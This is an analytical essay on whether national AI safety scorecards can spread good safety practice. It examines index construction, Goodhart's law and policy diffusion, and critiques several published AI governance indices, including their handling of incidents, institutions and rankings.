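# Can a common AI safety scorecard for countries spread good safety practice?

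## What a country scorecard is and how it could spread safety practice

A country scorecard is a published assessment of several countries against the same indicators, repeated at intervals so that readers can track each country over time. International organisations, charities and governments have published scorecards on school results, foreign aid, business regulation and epidemic readiness, and a few organisations now publish them on artificial intelligence (AI). An AI safety scorecard would grade governments on what they do to prevent serious harm from AI. It might assess, for example, whether the law requires developers to test their models before release, or whether any public body has the staff and access to check the results. Much of the concern is with frontier AI, meaning the most capable current models and the systems that developers build on them. Several governments have set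 up AI safety institutes to test such models and study their risks.

Such a scorecard is meant to get governments, and through them the companies they regulate, to take safety more seriously, share what they know and copy what works. But a government may game the scorecard by raising its score without changing anything the score should measure.

The way a scorecard presents its results affects what a government stands to gain. A ranking orders countries from first to last, so one country can rise only if another falls. A tier is a band of performance with fixed criteria, and any number of countries can reach it. For example, the top tier might include every country whose institute has tested a frontier model before release. But if a publisher gives the top mark to the best 5 per cent of countries, the bands work like a ranking, and a country can drop a band even if its own performance hasn't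 changed. In peer review, officials or experts from other countries examine a country, usually with its consent, and may give written advice without a score. *Governing the World at a Distance* (Broome and Quirk, 2015) uses "benchmarking" as the umbrella term for audits, rankings, indexes, targets and other comparative evaluations.

### From indicators to one number

A composite index is a single number made by rescaling several indicators, weighting them and adding them up. The *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators* (2008) explains in detail how to build one. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body of mostly rich democracies, wrote it with the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. The handbook cites a 2006 review that found more than 160 such indices.

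Rescaling comes first, because nobody can add a count of laws to a count of staff. One common method, min-max, places every country between the lowest and the highest value that any country has:

rescaled score = 100 × (country's value − lowest value) ÷ (highest value − lowest value)

If the best-staffed institute has 200 testers, the worst has none and country A has 60, then A scores 30 on testing. The makers then multiply each rescaled score by a weight, with the weights adding up to 1, and sum the results:

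index = (weight of laws × laws score) + (weight of testing × testing score)

Suppose country A has passed many laws and scores 90 on laws but 30 on testing. Country B has fewer laws and scores 50 on them, but its 130 testers earn it 65 on testing. Which country ranks higher then depends on how the scorecard's designers choose to score and weight the two categories, and those choices have nothing to do with either country.

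| Method | Country A | Country B | Ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 60 | 57.5 | A |
| Laws 40%, testing 60% | 54 | 59 | B |
| Laws 75%, testing 25% | 75 | 53.75 | A |
| Equal weights, scores multiplied instead of added | 52 | 57 | B |
| Laws 40%, testing 60%, after a third country hires 100 more testers | 48 | 46 | A |

With simple addition, A leads when laws carry more than about 47 per cent of the weight, and B leads below that. The OECD handbook states that weights are value judgements whichever technique produces them. Most indices use equal weights, which can look neutral and so hide the lack of any evidence for them. Weighting indicators equally can also weight subjects unequally. If an index has eight equally weighted indicators, six about laws and two about testing, laws get 75 per cent of the total weight. This mistake is easy to make in AI safety because a researcher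 can count laws and strategies from a desk, but the quality of testing is much harder to see from outside.

Adding scores also lets a strength offset a weakness, as A's 90 on laws offsets its 30 on testing, although a law that nobody can enforce may protect no one. Taking the geometric mean (with two indicators, the square root of their product) limits this and puts B ahead even at equal weights. Index makers who think that neither laws nor testing can replace the other have a good reason to prefer the geometric mean.

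In the last row of the table, the third country expands from 200 testers to 300. Nothing has changed in A or B, but their testing scores fall to 20 and 43, the gap between them narrows, and A overtakes B. Min-max scores are relative to the highest and lowest values, so a government can fall behind one country because a different country hired more testers. Fixed reference points avoid this, but someone has to decide where to set them.

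This arithmetic cannot make up for badly chosen indicators. Validity is how well a score measures what it claims to measure, and for AI safety the main threat to it is the gap between rules on paper (the laws, strategies and bodies that exist formally) and what happens in practice. The OECD handbook recommends that index makers decide whether they are measuring inputs or outputs. Its example is an innovation index that mixes research spending with new products, when only the products would show performance. The output of good AI safety policy is mostly harm that does not occur, which is very hard to count, so index makers will tend to measure inputs instead.

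Some statisticians conclude that one should publish the separate indicators without combining them. Those who favour a single number reply that it attracts the media, and that media interest attracts policymakers. Both points seem right. A single number is a poor description, but it makes a good headline, and the argument for scorecards as a tool of influence depends a good deal on such headlines.

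### From a score to behaviour

Kelley and Simmons (2019), in *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on global performance indicators, offer a general theory of that influence. They use the term for regularly published information on the relative performance of states, whether it comes from international organisations, campaigning groups, private firms or other states. They argue that indicators frame an issue, so that people think about a broad problem in the publisher's terms, and that they extend the authority of whoever creates them. Most importantly, indicators prompt repeated comparison, which makes governments worry about their own and their country's reputation. A minister can wait out a single critical report, but an annual indicator will rank the country again the next year.

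Reputational pressure, the push to change that comes from public comparison with others, needs an audience. Kelley and Simmons argue that ratings and rankings are good at attracting attention beyond elite policy circles, both from domestic groups and from abroad. An opposition party can cite a fall of ten places in an election campaign. Officials who already wanted a testing budget can cite the score to the finance ministry, and diplomats may have to explain it to allies. But the pressure depends on these people caring about AI safety. Voters who judge AI policy by jobs and electricity prices may not punish a government for a weak safety institute, and most of the pressure would then have to come from officials and from abroad.

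A low score can bring material penalties as well as embarrassment. Banks may charge more to deal with a country on a blacklist, and a donor state may withhold aid from one in the bottom tier. Such penalties can move governments that don't care about their image, but they also give governments more reason to game the score.

A scorecard can also help direct money to countries with gaps. If it shows that ten countries have AI laws but no one able to test a model, donors and the governments themselves can see where funding would help. The separate indicators are much more useful for this than the total, because a composite score of 57.5 doesn't show what to fund.

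Publishing a common set of indicators can also give countries a shared vocabulary. *The Janus Face of Valuation*, an article on why such indicators attract both deference and criticism, lists commensuration, the comparison of performances on a common metric, as one source of their power. If two governments mean the same thing by "pre-release test" or "serious incident", their officials can compare results. Otherwise, they may exchange documents for years and learn little. Indicators can provide this benefit without ranking countries.

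Finally, a scorecard could help governments learn from better performers. A country with a low score could see which countries scored well and find out what they do. Somebody would still have to explain how those countries test models, what the testing costs and what went wrong along the way, because a score doesn't include those details.

### How a practice spreads between countries

Political scientists have described this last hope more precisely. In *Introduction*, the opening article of a symposium on the worldwide spread of free markets and democracy, Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006) write that diffusion happens when other countries' earlier policy choices systematically affect a government's decisions. Their null hypothesis, that each government decides independently, is a serious possibility for AI. If an alarming accident led twenty governments to regulate in the same year, the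 laws would look like diffusion, and a scorecard published the year before would look effective, even if each government had ignored both the scorecard and the other nineteen.

Simmons and colleagues distinguish four channels: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

Coercion occurs when powerful countries, directly or through organisations they influence, change weaker countries' incentives. For example, a country with a large market might admit AI products only from countries above a certain score. *Policy Diffusion*, a later review of this literature, separates coercion from the other three channels because a stronger party enforces adoption, whereas in the others governments react to one another's choices. Coercion can spread a policy quickly, but adoption under coercion is not evidence that the policy is good.

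Countries compete with their economic equals for the same investment or export customers. One of the symposium's studies found that developing countries were much more likely to sign treaties protecting foreign investors once their main competitors had signed. It is unclear whether competition would strengthen or weaken AI safety practice. Buyers may prefer systems from countries with credible testing, in which case a high score would attract business and rivals would follow. But developers may prefer light rules, and a low score would then attract them. Simmons and colleagues note that the literature describes competition both as a force for efficient policy and as a race to the bottom, and a scorecard would supply the information for either.

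Learning means adopting a policy because evidence from elsewhere shows that it works. In the idealised (Bayesian) version, a government starts with a range of beliefs about what works, and each new piece of evidence shifts that range and usually narrows it, though not necessarily around the truth. Officials also have too little time to examine every country, so they look at the most visible successes, and a scorecard would strongly influence which countries they notice. Research in the same symposium on cuts to public employment in rich countries found that governments learned selectively. They acted on evidence that cuts helped the economy and heavily discounted evidence that larger public sectors were good for growth, apparently because expert opinion had already settled on cuts.

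Emulation means adopting a policy because respected countries have it, whether or not it works. Simmons and colleagues report a study by Strang and Chang of international labour treaties that guarantee welfare rights. Many countries ratified the treaties, but ratification led to higher welfare spending only in developed countries. The poorer countries lacked the means to carry the treaties out, though they may have signed in good faith. Emulation could easily lead a country to set up an AI safety institute that has a website but only four employees.

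In principle, one can distinguish learning from emulation. If governments are learning, they should be more likely to adopt a policy after it has measurably succeeded somewhere, and less likely after it has failed. Checking this requires a measure of success, which AI safety mostly lacks. Until someone can show that one way of testing models catches more dangerous faults than another, much of what looks like learning from the leaders of an AI safety scorecard will probably be emulation.

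### Where pressure and learning conflict

These routes sometimes reinforce one another, as when a bad score gives a minister a reason to ask which countries do better. But a government under reputational pressure gains by looking good, whereas other countries learn most from a government that is open about its failures. If an institute tests a model and later discovers that it missed a dangerous fault, its counterparts abroad would benefit from a full account. But if a scorecard or journalists count reported failures against a country, the institute has a reason to keep quiet, and a country that runs no tests has no failures to report. Rankings, unlike tiers, make this problem worse because a country that explains its methods to a rival helps the rival overtake it.

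When countries keep quiet about bad news, others also learn less. Simmons and colleagues cite economic models in which actors follow a few leaders and suppress their own private information, so the group makes worse choices than its members' combined knowledge would have supported. A scorecard that made its leaders very prominent and left everyone reluctant to report bad news would come close to those conditions.

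Goodhart's law describes a related problem. The economist Charles Goodhart originally observed, about British monetary policy, that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone puts pressure on it in order to control something (reprinted in Unintended Consequences' *A New Morality of Attainment (Goodhart's Law)*). *'Improving ratings'* (Strathern, 1997), an anthropologist's paper on audit in British universities, puts it more generally: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Suppose that, before anyone publishes a scorecard, countries with AI laws also tend to test models well, because governments that worry about AI do both. Laws are then a fair proxy for testing. Once laws earn points, governments that do not worry about AI will pass them too, and the proxy weakens. How far it weakens depends on how easily a government can raise its score without doing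 the underlying work. A government can easily write a strategy document, but would find it much harder to fake a record of tests that outsiders can inspect. Pressure can also reach the publisher, as the manipulation of the World Bank's Doing Business ranking showed.

### The chain that has to hold

For a scorecard to spread good safety practice, five things must happen in order. The score must be valid, governments must notice it, and they must change their rules in response. The new rules must then change what regulators and AI developers do. Finally, other countries must copy what worked.

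A chain like this is less likely to hold than it seems. If each step had a 70 per cent chance of holding, given that the earlier ones held, the whole chain would hold about 17 per cent of the time. The 70 per cent is only illustrative, and a scorecard could be worth publishing at much lower odds, since it costs little compared with most things governments do about AI. But success at one step is weak evidence of success at the next. A burst of new laws after publication suggests that governments noticed, though the labour treaties give reason not to assume that practice followed. Unlike failure at the other steps, a lack of validity can do harm. If governments ignore a score, nothing happens, whereas if they respond energetically to an invalid one, they may move money and staff away from work that was protecting people.

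No AI safety scorecard is old enough to have tested the whole chain, so most of the evidence has to come from older scorecards in other fields. To compare them fairly one has to ask the same six questions of each:

1. What did the scorecard measure: rules on paper, practice or results?
2. Who published it, and why would governments accept that publisher's judgement?
3. What stood behind the score: reputation alone, or also money, market access or sanctions?
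4. What changed afterwards, and would it have changed anyway?
5. Did knowledge cross borders, so that one country took up what had worked in another?
6. How did governments game the score, and how did readers misread it?

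## Two AI safety assessments of countries

Zeng, Lu, Guo and colleagues' *Global Index for AI Safety* (2025), published in February 2025, ranks 40 countries. Its lead author, Yi Zeng, is a professor at the Chinese Academy of Sciences and heads the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance. He also co-led *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), published in November 2026 under the name of the World Internet Conference, a Beijing-based international organisation. It grades 24 countries and states that this is not a ranking. No money, market access or sanction depends on either assessment, so any influence they have must come through reputation or learning.

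### A ranking of 40 countries

According to its preface, the 2025 index is meant to help governments recognise their own gaps, share experience and learn from one another, not to sort countries into "paragons or laggards". It nevertheless scores each country to one decimal place and ranks all 40. The United States leads with 76.0, followed by the United Kingdom (74.6), China (72.7) and South Korea (70.3). Twelve countries score above 40. The other 28 score between 27.9 (Argentina) and 15.8 (Peru), so a few points can move a country many places in the ranking.

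The scores come from six pillars, which contain 12 dimensions:

| Pillar | Dimensions | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Governance environment | Cybersecurity; AI safety incidents | Another index; an incident database |
| National institutions | Safety institutes, networks, laboratories and consortiums | Search of public information |
| Governance instruments | Laws; technical and policy frameworks | Search of public information |
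| Research | Papers; patents | Publication and patent databases |
| International participation | Government; industry; academia and civil society | Participation in ten declarations and meetings |
| Existential safety | Government planning; company planning | Government strategies; company grades |

The makers took their method from a broader project on AI governance, the AGILE Index. Its first edition, in February 2024, covered 14 countries, and the July 2025 edition covers 40 on 43 indicators. *AI Governance InternationaL Evaluation Index (AGILE Index) 2025* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2025) averages indicators to score each dimension, dimensions to score each pillar, and pillars to get the total. If the safety index is calculated the same way, each pillar is worth a sixth of the total, or 16.7 points. Having a national safety institution is the only dimension in its pillar, so it would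 count twice as much as publishing safety research papers, which shares a pillar with patents.

Cybersecurity has a large influence on the result. Half of the first pillar is the Global Cybersecurity Index of the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency. Cybersecurity counts again in the third pillar because most of the laws the makers found are about cybersecurity or information security, as they acknowledge. The entry for the United States is a Senate bill from the 2015–2016 Congress, China's is its Cybersecurity Law, and South Africa's is a bill from 2017. Secure networks matter for AI safety because a thief who steals a model can remove its safeguards, but a country could have excellent cybersecurity and still have nobody able to test a frontier model.

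### Recorded incidents lower a score

The other half of the first pillar comes from the OECD's AI Incidents Monitor, a public database of harms and hazards involving AI. Countries with more incidents in the database score lower.

The AGILE Index shows roughly how much this can matter. Its simpler formula for putting a count on a common scale is:

score = 50 + 25 × (country's value − average value) ÷ standard deviation

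The team then subtracts the result from 100, because incidents count against a country. A country one standard deviation above the average gets 25, and one the same distance below gets 75. That 50-point gap on one dimension becomes 25 points on the pillar and about 4 points on the total. Four points is enough to drop a country from 13th place to 26th. (The team's actual procedure repeats the calculation to deal with extreme values, so this is only an approximation.)

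A count of recorded incidents depends on how much goes wrong, how many people are looking and how freely they can publish. The database held 366 incidents for 2022 and 7,979 for the first ten months of 2024. This rise is almost certainly due to many more people using AI systems and many more journalists writing about them, rather than to the systems becoming 20 times as dangerous in two years. The AGILE Index uses both the number of incidents and that number divided by national income, but the division adjusts only for a country's size, not for its openness.

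A government that required companies to report AI failures, and published the reports, would probably see its recorded incidents rise and its score fall. The pressure to protect its reputation would then conflict directly with learning from those failures.

The makers describe the pillar as a measure of the safety challenges a country faces, and a country with many incidents does face more pressure to govern AI. That information is useful beside a readiness score, but including it in the total lowers a country's readiness score for having more challenges to deal with. The AGILE Index has the same problem. Rich countries average 71 on its environment pillar and middle-income countries average 72, although the rich ones mostly have stronger public institutions. Zeng and colleagues attribute the middle-income result to lower exposure to AI risk, but weaker recording of incidents would produce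 the same numbers.

### A pillar on which no government scores

The sixth pillar, existential safety, covers preparation for AI risks that threaten humanity's survival. Government planning makes up 60 per cent of the pillar's score, and all 40 governments score zero on it. The other 40 per cent comes from grades that the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, gave to AI companies in 2024.

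Only the United States, the United Kingdom and China have a graded company, and China's only graded company received an F. The pillar therefore separates countries mainly by where a few companies have their offices. The British score depends on the D given to Google DeepMind, a London-based laboratory with an American parent. The method table doesn't show how letters convert to points, but if a D were worth 25 out of 100, it would add about 1.7 points to the British total, which is 1.9 points higher than China's.

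Every country scores zero for planning, so that dimension doesn't affect the ranking. It may still be worth publishing, since "no government has a plan" is probably the most important finding in the index and a clear one for campaigners to use. But the stated criterion is the government's "strategic approach" to existential risk, which a ministry could probably satisfy with a document. Full marks would add 10 points to a country's total, enough to lift Peru from last place to about 22nd. The AGILE Index already has this problem. It gives a country 100 for having a national AI strategy and 0 for having none, whether or not the strategy works. By 2025 all 40 countries had one, so the indicator no longer distinguishes between them.

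### What counts as a safety institution

According to the *Global Index for AI Safety*, nine of the 40 countries have a national AI safety institution. The institutions include the British and American AI safety institutes, but some of the others are very different. France qualifies through an agreement between two public bodies to set up an evaluation programme. Argentina qualifies through the Artificial Intelligence Unit for Security (UIAAS), which is part of its security ministry.

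The index's only source for the Argentine unit is a government announcement about "new tools to combat cybercrime". On that evidence, the unit uses AI for policing, and nothing in the entry suggests that it tests AI models or studies their risks. The index seems to include the unit because its name contains "artificial intelligence" and "security", and the Spanish word "seguridad" can mean either security or safety.

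The effect on Argentina's rank looks large. Argentina took part in none of the ten international declarations and meetings in the fifth pillar, and the index lists no Argentine law or framework on AI safety. Yet it ranks 13th with 27.9 points, ahead of Italy, India and Switzerland. Denmark and Peru match Argentina on participation, laws and frameworks but have no listed institution, and they score 19.1 and 15.8. Readers can't work out from the published totals exactly how many points the unit earned, but full marks on the institutions pillar would be worth more than the gap between 13th place and last.

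This failure of validity also makes the index a poor guide for other countries. An official in Lima who copied the highest-ranked Latin American country would set up a cybercrime unit. The same appendix links to better examples, including Singapore's AI Verify and Britain's Inspect, two toolkits for testing AI systems, but readers have to open the links to find out which entries are worth copying.

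### Saudi Arabia's eleventh place

Saudi Arabia came 11th with 43.9 points. Economy Middle East's *Saudi Arabia ranks first regionally, 11th globally in AI safety* soon reported the two ranks but not the score. It said Saudi Arabia attributed its ranking to its research, its governance framework and its part in international summits. It also said the kingdom contributes 8.3 per cent of all AI safety research published globally.

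In the index, 8.3 per cent is the share of Saudi Arabia's own AI papers that deal with safety. The index counts 217 Saudi safety papers out of roughly 33,000 from the 40 countries, or about 0.7 per cent. The article therefore overstated the Saudi contribution by a factor of about 12.

Leaders MENA, a regional news outlet, instead attributed Saudi Arabia's 11th place to the accreditation of 46 Saudi AI companies under an ethics programme in Riyadh, but none of the 12 dimensions measures company accreditation. Cybersecurity probably did help. The kingdom's National Cybersecurity Authority (2025) notes that the ITU placed the country in the top "role-modelling" tier of its 2024 index, which feeds directly into the first pillar. Saudi Arabia is also one of nine countries credited in the assessment with both a safety law (its Anti-Cyber Crime Law) and a technical framework.

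So a government did notice the index, as the theory of reputational pressure predicts. But the coverage presented the rank as an award, and neither article mentions anything that Saudi Arabia still lacks. The obvious gap to mention was a national safety institution, since the index lists none for the country. Flattering publicity may still have some value if officials later feel they have a rank to defend, but they could defend it through more cybersecurity and summit attendance, without creating a safety institution.

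### Grades without a ranking

The World Internet Conference report is much more cautious about comparing countries. It says its sample serves only its own analysis and that nobody should read the results as a ranking or judgement of any country. Its other caveats justify this caution. The team picked the 24 countries partly for variety (13 high-income, eight upper-middle-income and three poorer) and partly because enough public information existed about them. Governments differ in how much they publish and in how easily outsiders can open their websites, so the report warns that an arrangement may exist even if the researchers found no evidence of it. A ranking would therefore mark countries down for disclosing little, even if their safety arrangements were good.

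The team therefore did not calculate an overall score for any country, or a score for any of the six broad areas it examined. It graded countries separately on 22 indicators, using tiers from S (the highest) through A, B and C to D. Its chart of the results groups countries by income and lists them alphabetically within each group. The disclaimer makes it harder to misuse the results as a ranking, but a newspaper could still count each country's top grades and print a league table.

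The 22 indicators are divided into 130 yes-or-no questions, such as whether a country has a reporting channel for AI incidents. The researchers recorded a document and its publisher for each answer. Laws and institutions count if they existed on 31 August 2026, and actions such as enforcement or exercises count if they took place between January 2024 and that date. General cybersecurity and data-protection laws do not count, because a rule has to address AI explicitly. European Union regulations count for France, Germany and Italy, whereas the earlier index's list of national laws leaves out the EU's AI Act. The later assessment is better on both points.

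The tiers work by conditions instead of points. The researchers start at S and move down until a country meets all the requirements of a tier, so a strength in one place cannot always make up for a missing requirement elsewhere. Indicator 3.2, on incident reporting, shows how this works. It asks whether a country has:

1. an official channel for reporting AI incidents;
2. a legal duty to report them;
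3. rules that cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not;
4. formal arrangements for passing incident information between institutions or to the public;
5. published official records, since 2024, of receiving or handling specific AI incidents;
6. official responses to incidents that appear in public databases.

The table applies the tier rules to some hypothetical countries.

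| What the country has | Tier |
|---|---|
| None of the six | D |
| A published record of handling an incident, and nothing else | C |
| A reporting channel that nobody has used | B |
| A channel, a legal duty and sharing arrangements, but no sign that anyone has used them | B |
| A channel, a legal duty and a published record of handling an incident | A |
| All of those, plus sharing arrangements and either near-miss rules or official responses to publicly recorded incidents | S |

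The most useful feature is the requirement for moving from B to A. A government must show that officials have dealt with a real case, and passing more laws is not enough. This makes the top tiers much harder to game than the institutions pillar of the earlier index. It also reverses the treatment of openness, since a published incident that officials handled now helps a country, whereas the earlier index counted recorded incidents against it.

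The rules also have faults. The lower tiers reward formal schemes more than practice. A country that has published its handling of a real incident but lacks a formal scheme can get a C, while a country with an unused web form gets a B. A small country may be unable to rise above B because it has had no serious AI incident. And a country can reach S, the top tier, without any rule on near misses, although the indicator has "near-miss sharing" in its name. Near misses are probably the most valuable incidents to share, since other countries can learn from them before anyone is hurt. The indicator could easily make sharing them a condition for S.

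The conditions also don't cover how well officials handled an incident, so a careless investigation would get the same "yes" as a competent one. The assessment comes closer to measuring practice than its predecessor, but it still doesn't measure results.

### Countries join more than they share

The report treats a rating of S or A as a sign of relatively stable arrangements. Of the 24 countries, 14 reach one of these tiers for joining international mechanisms, but only seven do for sharing risk information across borders and six for incident reporting. The other indicators show the same pattern. Sixteen countries reach S or A for setting and updating standards, but only five do for controlling the deployment of risky systems, where tier A requires that a regulator has actually suspended, withdrawn or restricted such a system.

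The gap between 14 and seven matters most for a scorecard that aims to spread good practice, because it suggests that many governments attend the meetings but do not routinely tell one another what has gone wrong.

But some of the gap comes from the tier rules. A country can get an A for joining if it takes part in multilateral talks such as those at the United Nations, sits on the international committee for AI standards and has hosted a conference. To get an A for sharing, it must have taken part in a multinational emergency exercise with an AI scenario and have either an information-sharing agreement that covers AI or a joint safety notice with a foreign institution. A country with several active agreements gets a B if it has never joined such an exercise, so quite possibly more than seven countries share information. Because an A is harder to earn on some indicators than on others, these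 counts show roughly where countries are weak but don't reliably show how weak they are.

The report does use its findings as a learning tool should, by turning the weak indicators into proposals for cooperation that don't depend on how countries rank. The proposals include a common set of fields for incident reports, arrangements for sharing near misses, and joint exercises. For model testing, the report suggests that countries start by comparing methods and running evaluations together, and only later explore recognising one another's results.

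### What the two designs make possible

| | *Global Index for AI Safety* | World Internet Conference |
|---|---|---|
| Countries | 40 | 24 |
| Result | One score and a rank | 22 separate tiers |
| Can a strength offset a gap? | Yes, across the whole index | Only where a tier's conditions allow alternatives |
| Effect of a published incident | Lowers the score | Can raise the tier if officials handled it |
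| Cybersecurity laws | Count | Do not count unless they address AI |
| What a government can get from it | A headline, and a list of institutions and laws | A list of missing arrangements |

The second design is far more useful to a minister deciding what to do next. If the country has a B on incident reporting, the published conditions show what an A requires, whereas the earlier index's score of 43.9 doesn't show what to improve. But the earlier index is much easier to report in a single line, and a government that dislikes its place has a stronger reason to respond. The second design puts much less pressure on governments, because nearly all of them can find a few good grades to publicise among their 22.

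Both assessments depend on what governments and companies publish, so they reward disclosure even when the practices disclosed are not good. The World Economic Forum opinion article *Turning measurement into momentum so agile governance can keep pace with AI* says that countries with public governance data score markedly higher on the AGILE Index. It concludes that transparency drives progress by allowing comparison and policy learning. That may be true, but the correlation is poor evidence for it, because researchers who search public documents will find more in countries that publish more.

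### Whether either assessment changed policy

The evidence so far shows that people have noticed the assessments, but little more. Saudi publicity used the 2025 index. DG Trésor, the French finance ministry's treasury department, cites it in the endnotes to a paper on AI in Saudi Arabia, so at least some officials abroad have consulted it. The World Economic Forum article praises the AGILE Index as a tool for learning, but names no government that has learned from it. None of these sources mentions a law, budget or institution that anyone changed because of a score, or a practice that one country copied from another after its officials read either assessment.

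Such silence is weak evidence, because ministers rarely credit a foreign ranking for their decisions. The timing also makes an effect hard to detect. Governments had set up most of the listed safety institutions between November 2023 and November 2024, before the index existed, and most of the technical and policy frameworks dated from 2024. Any growth after February 2025 would have continued an existing trend. The World Internet Conference report is too recent to have had much effect. It is planned as an annual series, and a second edition with the same conditions would at least show which countries that only had a rule in the first edition now had a record of using it.

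The clearest link between the AGILE Index and policy is a case in which a policy change affected the index. The United States fell from first to second place in 2025, behind China, mainly because it had repealed a presidential order on safe and trustworthy AI. Zeng and colleagues treated the repeal as a loss of regulation and lowered the American score, although their method appendix still gives the United States as an example of a country with a comprehensive AI law in force. A publisher in Beijing thus ranked China above the United States for having steadier AI policies, and American officials who had just chosen to repeal the order had little reason to accept the ranking as neutral.

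## The Global Index on Responsible AI and the OECD.AI Index

The Global Center on AI Governance, a think tank in South Africa, publishes the Global Index on Responsible AI, which ranks countries on how well they protect human rights as AI spreads. Governments that distrust a publisher in Beijing may find a South African one easier to accept. The OECD.AI Index covers national AI policy in general, including research and skills. Safety is only part of each index, and neither rewards or penalizes countries except through publicity. For the designer of a safety scorecard, the two indexes are mostly useful as evidence of how governments react to an AI score.

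### Researchers around the world gather the evidence

The Global Center on AI Governance published the first edition of its index in June 2024 and the second in July 2026, recruiting a worldwide network of researchers for each. *The Global Index on Responsible AI calls for better human rights protections*, an article by IDRC, a Canadian funder of the project, reports 160 researchers for the first edition. The Center's *GCG Annual Report* (2026) reports that more than 150 researchers collected over 100,000 data points for the second.

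In *Invitation to Collaborate*, the Center's executive director, Fola Adeleke, asked research organisations in Europe and North America to join. Each would do about 20 hours of training and then 40 to 60 hours of collecting and reviewing data for one or more countries. The work was unpaid in those regions because the Center was keeping its money for poorer and underrepresented ones.

Local researchers can read a country's documents in the original language and know where its ministries publish them, but they don't have much time. With 135 countries, 100,000 data points come to about 740 per country. If one country takes 60 hours, that leaves about five minutes for each data point. Many are probably simple fields, such as a date or a yes or no, and five minutes is enough to find a law and record whether it is binding. It is probably not enough to find out how well a regulator enforces that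 law.

The 2026 edition scores countries on five dimensions: AI use in public services, ethics and sustainability, inclusion and diversity, labour and skills, and trust and safety. The five seem to count equally, since Nigeria's overall score of 45.93 is exactly the average of its published scores on them. If so, trust and safety makes up a fifth of the total, and a country can offset a poor result there with good policies on job training.

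### More frameworks, most of them voluntary

The average country scores about 35 out of 100, according to the Center's press release, carried by the business news site Zawya. The release also compares how many of the index's topics a country's laws, strategies and guidelines cover on average.

| | Global South | Global North |
|---|---|---|
| Topics covered, first edition | 2.5 | 8.2 |
| Topics covered, second edition | 4.7 | 11.1 |
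| Increase | 2.2 (88%) | 2.9 (35%) |
| Share of framework cases that are non-binding | 78% | 42% |
| Average score, 2026 | 27 | 55 |

The Center emphasises the 88 per cent figure, but the richer countries added more topics in absolute terms, and the gap between the two groups widened from 5.7 topics to 6.4. A rise of two topics may also take less work than it suggests, because one national strategy with a paragraph each on children and gender could cover both.

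The researchers found evidence of implementation in 55 per cent of cases where a country has an active framework, and in 45 per cent of such cases in the Global South. These figures probably understate slightly what governments will eventually do, because the researchers counted evidence only up to September 2025, and a strategy from that summer had almost no time to produce any. Still, the pattern looks much like that of the welfare treaties that poorer countries signed without the means to carry them out. Governments also seem more willing to regulate others than themselves. While 58 per cent of countries have some framework on transparency in AI, only 18 per cent require the government to disclose the AI systems it uses.

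The Center helpfully reports implementation separately from the existence of a framework, so readers who look beyond the ranking can see how much of the growth comes from frameworks that have not been put into practice.

### Little of the growth can be traced to the index

Timing is the simplest problem with crediting the index. The second edition covers November 2023 to September 2025, but the first edition came out in June 2024, so about a third of the period had passed before any government could have seen its score. Ministries also take time to write a strategy, so some of the frameworks that appeared in late 2024 must have been well under way by June.

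There were other causes too. The Global Center on AI Governance's *AI Governance Fails to Deliver* (2024), the press release for the first edition, describes UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education and culture, as key to building countries' capacity on AI. Over the same years, generative AI reached a large part of the world's population, which would have put AI on most governments' agendas with or without an index. The index can't be used to compare scored countries with the several dozen the Center left unscored, because it lacks the same data on the unscored countries' frameworks.

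Direct evidence of influence would be a strategy or law that cites the index. Adeleke writes in the email that the first edition's findings informed national AI strategies in Colombia and Kenya, and that UNESCO and the UN Development Programme cited them in reports. This is the most specific claim of influence for any of the AI indices so far, and it deserves some weight. But the publisher made it in a message meant to attract volunteers, and the message doesn't identify which findings either government used or what either government did differently as a result.

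Even if the claim is right, the ranking may not have been what mattered. The Center's staff sit on national and regional advisory bodies and have contributed to AI strategies. The Center also runs the secretariat of a network in which policymakers from seven African and Asian countries, including Kenya, discuss AI governance. A Kenyan official could have learned of the findings from a colleague in that network without caring where Kenya ranked. Knowledge would still have crossed borders, but this would support funding networks at least as much as publishing scores.

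This closeness to governments also creates a conflict of interest, because the Center could grade a strategy that its own staff helped to write. There is no sign that it favours its own country, South Africa, which ranks 77th.

### Nigeria's rise of 42 places

Nigeria ranked 38th of 135 in 2026, the highest place in Africa. According to the Nigerian newspaper Premium Times, Bosun Tijani, the minister responsible for the digital economy, said the 42-place rise reflected "the deliberate work being done" on the country's AI ecosystem. He promised further investment in infrastructure, talent and governance frameworks.

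Some of the rise probably reflects real policy. The Center praised Nigeria's 2025 national AI strategy for promoting AI literacy. It also praised the country's data protection law and a 2025 directive under it, which protect children's data and prohibit decisions based solely on automated processing. Rules like these can do more than a voluntary strategy if they are enforced.

But the method also changed between editions. The first covered 19 thematic areas in three dimensions (human rights, governance and capacities), according to ICTworks, a site on technology in international development. For the second, the Global Center on AI Governance promised "new thematic dimensions" in its *Open Call* for web developers. The Netherlands and Germany led the ranking in 2024, but neither is in the top three in 2026.

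Nigeria's own scores show how much such a change could matter:

| Dimension | Nigeria's score |
|---|---|
| AI use in public services | 23.65 |
| Labour and skills | 40.85 |
| Ethics and sustainability | 49.63 |
| Inclusion and diversity | 52.06 |
| Trust and safety | 63.45 |

Without the trust and safety dimension, Nigeria's average would drop from 45.9 to 41.5. South Africa is 39 places lower with 29.68 points, so one place in this part of the table corresponds to about 0.4 points. Nigeria would therefore fall roughly ten places if other countries' scores stayed the same, although removing the dimension would change their averages too. To separate the effects of policy changes from those of the new method, the Center would have to score the old evidence under the new rules. Until it publishes that comparison, the 42 places are not a reliable measure of how much Nigeria improved.

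The minister's reaction resembled the Saudi publicity for the safety index. He treated the rank as confirmation of work already done, and his reported remarks don't mention the score of 23.65 for public services, the one dimension about the government's own use of AI. Others in Nigeria paid more attention to the gaps. *Global AI Governance Report Highlights Nigeria’s Progress*, from the Nigerian campaigning group Media Rights Agenda, also reported a call for a stronger framework. Whitehead (2026), in *Nigeria Tops Africa on Responsible AI Governance Index*, warned that good governance scores are not the same as deploying AI. So the index reached the domestic audience that reputational pressure depends on, although it's too early to say whether the pressure will lead to anything.

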